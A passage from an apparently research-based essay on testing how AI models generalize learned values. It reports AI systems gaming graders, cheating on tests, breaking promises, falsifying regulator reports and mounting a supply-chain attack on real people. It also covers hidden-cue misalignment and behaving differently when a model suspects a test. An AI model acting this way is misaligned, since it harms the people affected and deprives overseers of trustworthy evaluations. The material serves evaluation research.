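Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them after training. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents that give opposite accounts of what the grader and another party want. One copy might read that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other reads the reverse. If the model cares about what the grader rewards, the two copies will behave differently. With R for how often a copy shows some behaviour, the difference is

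$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where copy 1 believes that the grader wants the behaviour and the other party doesn't, and copy 2 believes the opposite. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It correctly identified the favoured party in most comparisons, although the model trained to please users sometimes appeared to favour the grader slightly. They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

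In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On the scale above, the difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

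The late version was therefore honest in 91% of the cases where it thought the grader wanted honesty, even though it believed OpenAI's leadership preferred that it finish the task. Someone who saw only those cases might conclude that it valued keeping promises.

The researchers also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while results on conflicts between users, leadership and European law changed much less. This makes it less likely that later versions of the model were simply better at acting on whatever they read. The increase was clear on some coding tests but small or uncertain on others, so it may depend on whether a task resembles the model's training.

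Learning to cheat seems to strengthen the motive to satisfy the grader. gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 33 percentage points. A version that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the average shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in a version trained to cheat.

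Adding examples that separate the motives worked well for the charter and profit, but it may not work here. In the toy problem, the corresponding rule would be "an act is wrong if the teacher will call it wrong". That rule fits A, B and C, and it would fit any verdict on the white lie, the surgery or any other act, because every verdict comes from the teacher. Similarly, developers could add a case where the grader's usual preference differs from their own intentions. If they grade it correctly, a model that predicts the new grade will still get the reward. If they grade it incorrectly, training will push the model away from what they intended.

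Inoculation can reduce the damage when a grader rewards cheating, because telling the model that cheating is acceptable in training brings the instructions closer to what the grader rewards. But Højmark and colleagues say the remedy is only partial and can still generalize badly. It also doesn't stop a model from learning to look for what the grader rewards.

Reinforcement learning may not always produce a model that serves the grader. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted when users tried to undermine them. This is good evidence that rewarding better behaviour improves models' behaviour across a wide range of cases. But a model that had learned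 to seek the grader's approval would also behave well on any benchmark it took for a graded test, so we can't tell from higher scores alone whether a model learned to be beneficial or to seek approval.

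## Testing how learned values extend to new cases

A high score is evidence that a learner acquired one value rather than another only if a learner with the other value would have scored lower. A tester therefore has to identify the rival rules that fit the training examples, then build cases on which those rules disagree. Before running the test, the tester also has to set the correct verdict for each case and a limit on how often the learner may fail. The test should require the learner to act in situations that span several topics and settings.

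### Cases that separate the rival rules

Suppose a learner was trained on acts A, B and C. The tester hopes it has learned the sensible longer rule, that harm is wrong when it is done through deceit or without consent, and wants to rule out the three rules on the shortlist.

| Rule | White lie | Open shove | Surgery with consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not deceive" | wrong | permitted | permitted |
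| "Do not harm" | permitted | wrong | wrong |
| "Do not harm by deceiving" | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Harm is wrong by deceit or without consent | permitted | wrong | permitted |

No two rows are the same, so we can distinguish the four rules using these three kinds of case. If any one column were removed, two of the rules would have identical rows.

Randomly chosen cases are a poor test of how learned values extend to new cases. Suppose 1% of everyday cases are contested. A learner with the wrong rule can misjudge every contested case and still score 99%. A learner with the right rule that slips at random on 2% of cases scores 98%, so a developer who compared the two scores would pick the one with the wrong rule. A random test of 100 cases also has a 37% chance of containing no contested case at all.

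Ordinary cases are still useful because they can expose a rule that the tester never thought to list. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper on OpenAI's method, describes removing identifying details from real conversations and having a new model continue them. OpenAI notes that these replayed conversations represent only risks above a certain prevalence, while targeted tests can look for extremely rare behaviour. A contested moral case may well be too rare for replayed conversations to represent.

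Asking a model for its principles takes much less work than watching it act, but the answers can be misleading. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The AI clerks that quoted the charter and then hired the cheapest crew also acted against what they had said. A test for the open shove should therefore give an agent a reason to jump a queue, rather than only ask it whether shoving is wrong.

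### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the learner faces n independent contested cases and gets them all right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Failure rates that would make a clean run less than 5% likely can be ruled out with 95% confidence, which leaves

$$p \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%.

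| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The acceptable failure rate depends on the stakes and on how often contested cases arise. At 1%, a system that meets 10,000 such cases a day makes 100 mistakes daily. The tester should fix the rate in advance, because it is easy to relax the standard after seeing the results, or to keep testing until one set has no failures. A learner that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten such sets.

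The bound covers only the kind of case tested, so 300 correct verdicts on white lies give no bound for open shoves. Drug researchers have the same problem with side effects, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that they can apply the rule to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If a tester spreads 300 trials evenly over ten topics, each topic gets 30, and the bound for each is about 10%.

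The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one white lie may provide little more evidence than a single trial, since a learner that gets the first right will probably get the rest right for the same reason.

A clean result also depends on how well the grader notices failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Similarly, if the grader testing a value learner misses half of the failures, 300 apparently clean trials only bound the true failure rate at about 2%.

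### Success in one new setting

Testers would need fewer trials if success in one unfamiliar setting predicted success in others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on at most 128 examples from one dataset, then tested them on seven others.

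The largest OPT model scored 96% on new questions from its training dataset and 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset, but 49.7% on another, which is no better than guessing. The largest OLMo2 model scored 70% on that last dataset but 61% on science questions, where OPT scored 77%. So which model seems to generalize better depends on the test.

A model that has learned its training task better will usually do better everywhere, which can make any two tests seem to agree. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each test score from the score on the training dataset and kept only the difference:

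$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t^{\text{train}})$$

Here s is the model's score at stage t of fine-tuning, d is the unfamiliar dataset, and f is the prediction. The study then measured whether the differences for two datasets rose and fell together, and found no overall pattern. The differences for the same two datasets could move together in one model and in opposite directions in another, and larger models were no more consistent.

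This is compatible with the linear relationships that Mukherjee and colleagues found between performance in trained and new domains, because Boglioni and colleagues removed the part that those relationships describe. A tester may be able to predict roughly how a model will do in a new domain from how well it learned the old one, but can't assume that a model that beats the prediction in medicine will also beat it in law. The study covers a single language task and no moral ones, in models that are now old, so it gives testers a reason to try several settings but doesn't estimate how much values vary between them.

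### Failures that need a cue

Some failures appear only when a prompt resembles the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined three ways of preventing emergent misalignment: mixing in good examples, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, and making the bad behaviour acceptable in the training prompts, as inoculation does. All three seemed to work on the standard questions, but the misalignment returned when the researchers added cues from the training data.

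| Treatment of the insecure-code examples | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed with good examples (20% insecure code) | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Followed by 10,000 good examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% |
| Requests ask for insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

In the first two rows, the cue is an instruction to answer in a Python template. In the last row, it is a note that the answer is for a class. The result in that row qualifies the earlier finding that explicit requests for insecure code prevent broad misalignment, although the effect in GPT-4o was very small.

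The cue needn't involve code. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The misaligned answers were not limited to bad recipes, so the cue brought out the same broad misbehaviour as in untreated models.

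The cues that trigger a learned behavior can be hard to guess. In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and a standing instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models nearly always said they were Hitler when given that instruction, and almost never did without it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often had the same effect as the original one. The results varied widely between training runs, and far fewer cues worked when the training data used a different instruction.

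These experiments were small and used supervised fine-tuning, while companies also rely on reinforcement learning. The treatments are still worth using because they lower the overall rate of misbehaviour. Training on the model's own answers, or including written reasoning in the examples, reduced the problem further but didn't remove it.

Tests can easily miss misalignment that depends on a cue in the prompt. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with a Python template, and one test prompt in a thousand happens to use one. The model then has about a 94% chance of passing all 300 trials in a test. If every prompt used the template, its chance of passing even 30 trials would be about 1 in 2,000. Dubiński and colleagues think that testers who haven't seen the bad training data are unlikely to guess the cues. Developers should therefore give testers the training examples,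 and testers should present contested cases in the formats and settings those examples used.

### Forecasting effects across 66 values

Nobody can test every value in every setting, so it would help to know before training which cases to test. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how training a model on one value changes its behaviour on others, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting a user's choices.

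They trained four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using two methods. One trained the model on 5,000 answers that followed the value. The other used 4,000 pairs of answers and trained the model to prefer the one that followed the value more closely. Public data contained enough pairs for only 49 of the values, so the main comparison covers models trained on those 49 and scored on all 66.

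The test consisted of 11,188 situations in which two values recommend different actions. A language model judged how far each response followed the value in question. If a is the average score for a value before training and a′ the score after training on another value, the effect is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

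A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so G is 0.25. A fall from 0.6 to 0.45 gives −0.25. Training on a value raised that value's score by an average of 26% to 42% of the gap, depending on the model and method. Effects on other values were smaller. In one of the Qwen models, their average size was 0.18, compared with 0.33 for the trained value.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects without using the training data. For each value, they had each base model write answers that supported the value and answers that opposed it, and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The average difference in activations between the two sets is that value's direction. If two values have similar directions, training on one should raise the other.

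Across all the models and methods, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with only 0.05 for similarity between written descriptions of the values. Similarity between the texts of example answers correlated with the effects considerably better than description similarity did, but not as well as activation similarity. It therefore seems that we can learn very little about a value's side effects from a written description of it, and more from examples of the value in use.

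A correlation of 0.45 is useful but modest. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, a method with this correlation would order two effects correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 52% for the written descriptions. No method of this kind could be perfect, because it relies on a symmetric measure of similarity and training effects aren't symmetric. Liu and colleagues estimate that a symmetric measure could reach a correlation of at most about 0.89, which corresponds to ordering about 86% of pairs correctly, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

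The effects were similar across experiments, with an average correlation of 0.76. Most of the disagreement came from the training method. Correlations were 0.87 to 0.94 between two models trained by the same method, but 0.58 to 0.69 when the methods differed. A developer who wants to forecast side effects from someone else's experiment should therefore look for one that used the same method, even if it used a different model.

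Before training, a developer could use the activations to choose which values to teach together. Liu and colleagues trained models on 64 sets of six values. To test whether the training held, they inserted a reply that violated a value into the conversation, had the user say "Tell me more", and checked whether the model returned to the value. Models trained on sets with more similar activations held to their values better, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' descriptions didn't predict this reliably. A developer could also use the forecasts to decide which side effects to test first.

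The forecasts can't replace those tests, because they rank effects without giving their size and concern whole values rather than particular contested cases. The test also measures priorities more than skill. Each situation makes the model favour one value over another, so a model that became both kinder and more honest might show no change where the two conflict. A set of values can also be coherent without being good. Liu and colleagues left out values whose opposite a model would refuse to demonstrate, such as a ban on helping to build biological weapons, so their method is untested on some of the most important prohibitions.

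### When people disagree about the right verdict

All this assumes that the tester knows the correct verdict, but people disagree about many cases. If people split 60 to 40 in favour of permitting a white lie, a learner that always permits it agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. No learner can do better, so none could reach a pass mark of 99% on such a case.

One response is to train a model to match the spread of people's opinions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a small Llama model to reproduce how Americans answer survey questions. In one question, 53.8% called more federal spending on education a top priority and 34.0% called it important but not a top priority. Jo measured how much probability would have to move between answers, and how far, for the model's distribution to match the public's. Fine-tuning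 reduced this distance from an average of 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen.

Whether the skill carried over to other topics depended on how closely the topics were related. A model trained on answers from a quiz show lost some of its creative ability. These results come from a single model with one billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for larger ones.

Matching the distribution of people's judgments is a good test of whether a learner understands what people think, but a poor guide to how the learner should act. A learner that permitted the white lie 60% of the time and refused it 40% of the time would agree with a randomly chosen person only 52% of the time. It would also treat identical requests differently for no reason.

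Someone must have the authority to say which decisions count as correct. A personal assistant could defer to its user on matters that affect nobody else. For a public system, the developer usually decides, and Liu and colleagues remark that leading companies largely settle such questions through internal philosophical discussion. A tester can't make that choice legitimate, but can report who gave each verdict and how many people disagreed. When people are evenly divided on a case, the correct behaviour may be to ask or to explain the disagreement, and the tester can score that instead.

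Testers should collect the verdicts before they see the learner's answers, because a fluent justification can make almost any answer look acceptable. Using a language model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues used the same model to write their test situations and to judge the responses. If a judge confuses the same concepts as the learner, such as harm and deceit, it will approve the learner's mistakes.

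### When a model suspects a test

Contested cases tend to look artificial, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and all six behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results in opposite directions. The models may have been trying to satisfy the test but guessing wrongly what it measured.

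A model can behave better when told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 7% of the time, compared with 34% without it. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

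Testers can't rely on models to say when they suspect a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Internal measurements can reveal more. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped some choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

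Without that information, a tester has to discount clean results. Suppose a learner passes 300 trials but recognizes 80% of them as tests, and the tester doesn't know which ones. In the worst case, only the other 60 show how the learner behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 5% on its failure rate instead of 1%.

Failed tests need less discounting than passed ones. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it attacked were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated is dangerous.

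A tester can estimate how suspecting a test affects a learner's behaviour by running the same contested cases with and without a statement that they are a test, and by embedding them in real conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring is especially useful for a value learner because users will eventually bring it contested cases. If the learner fails users' cases more often than the matching test cases, the test bound is too optimistic.
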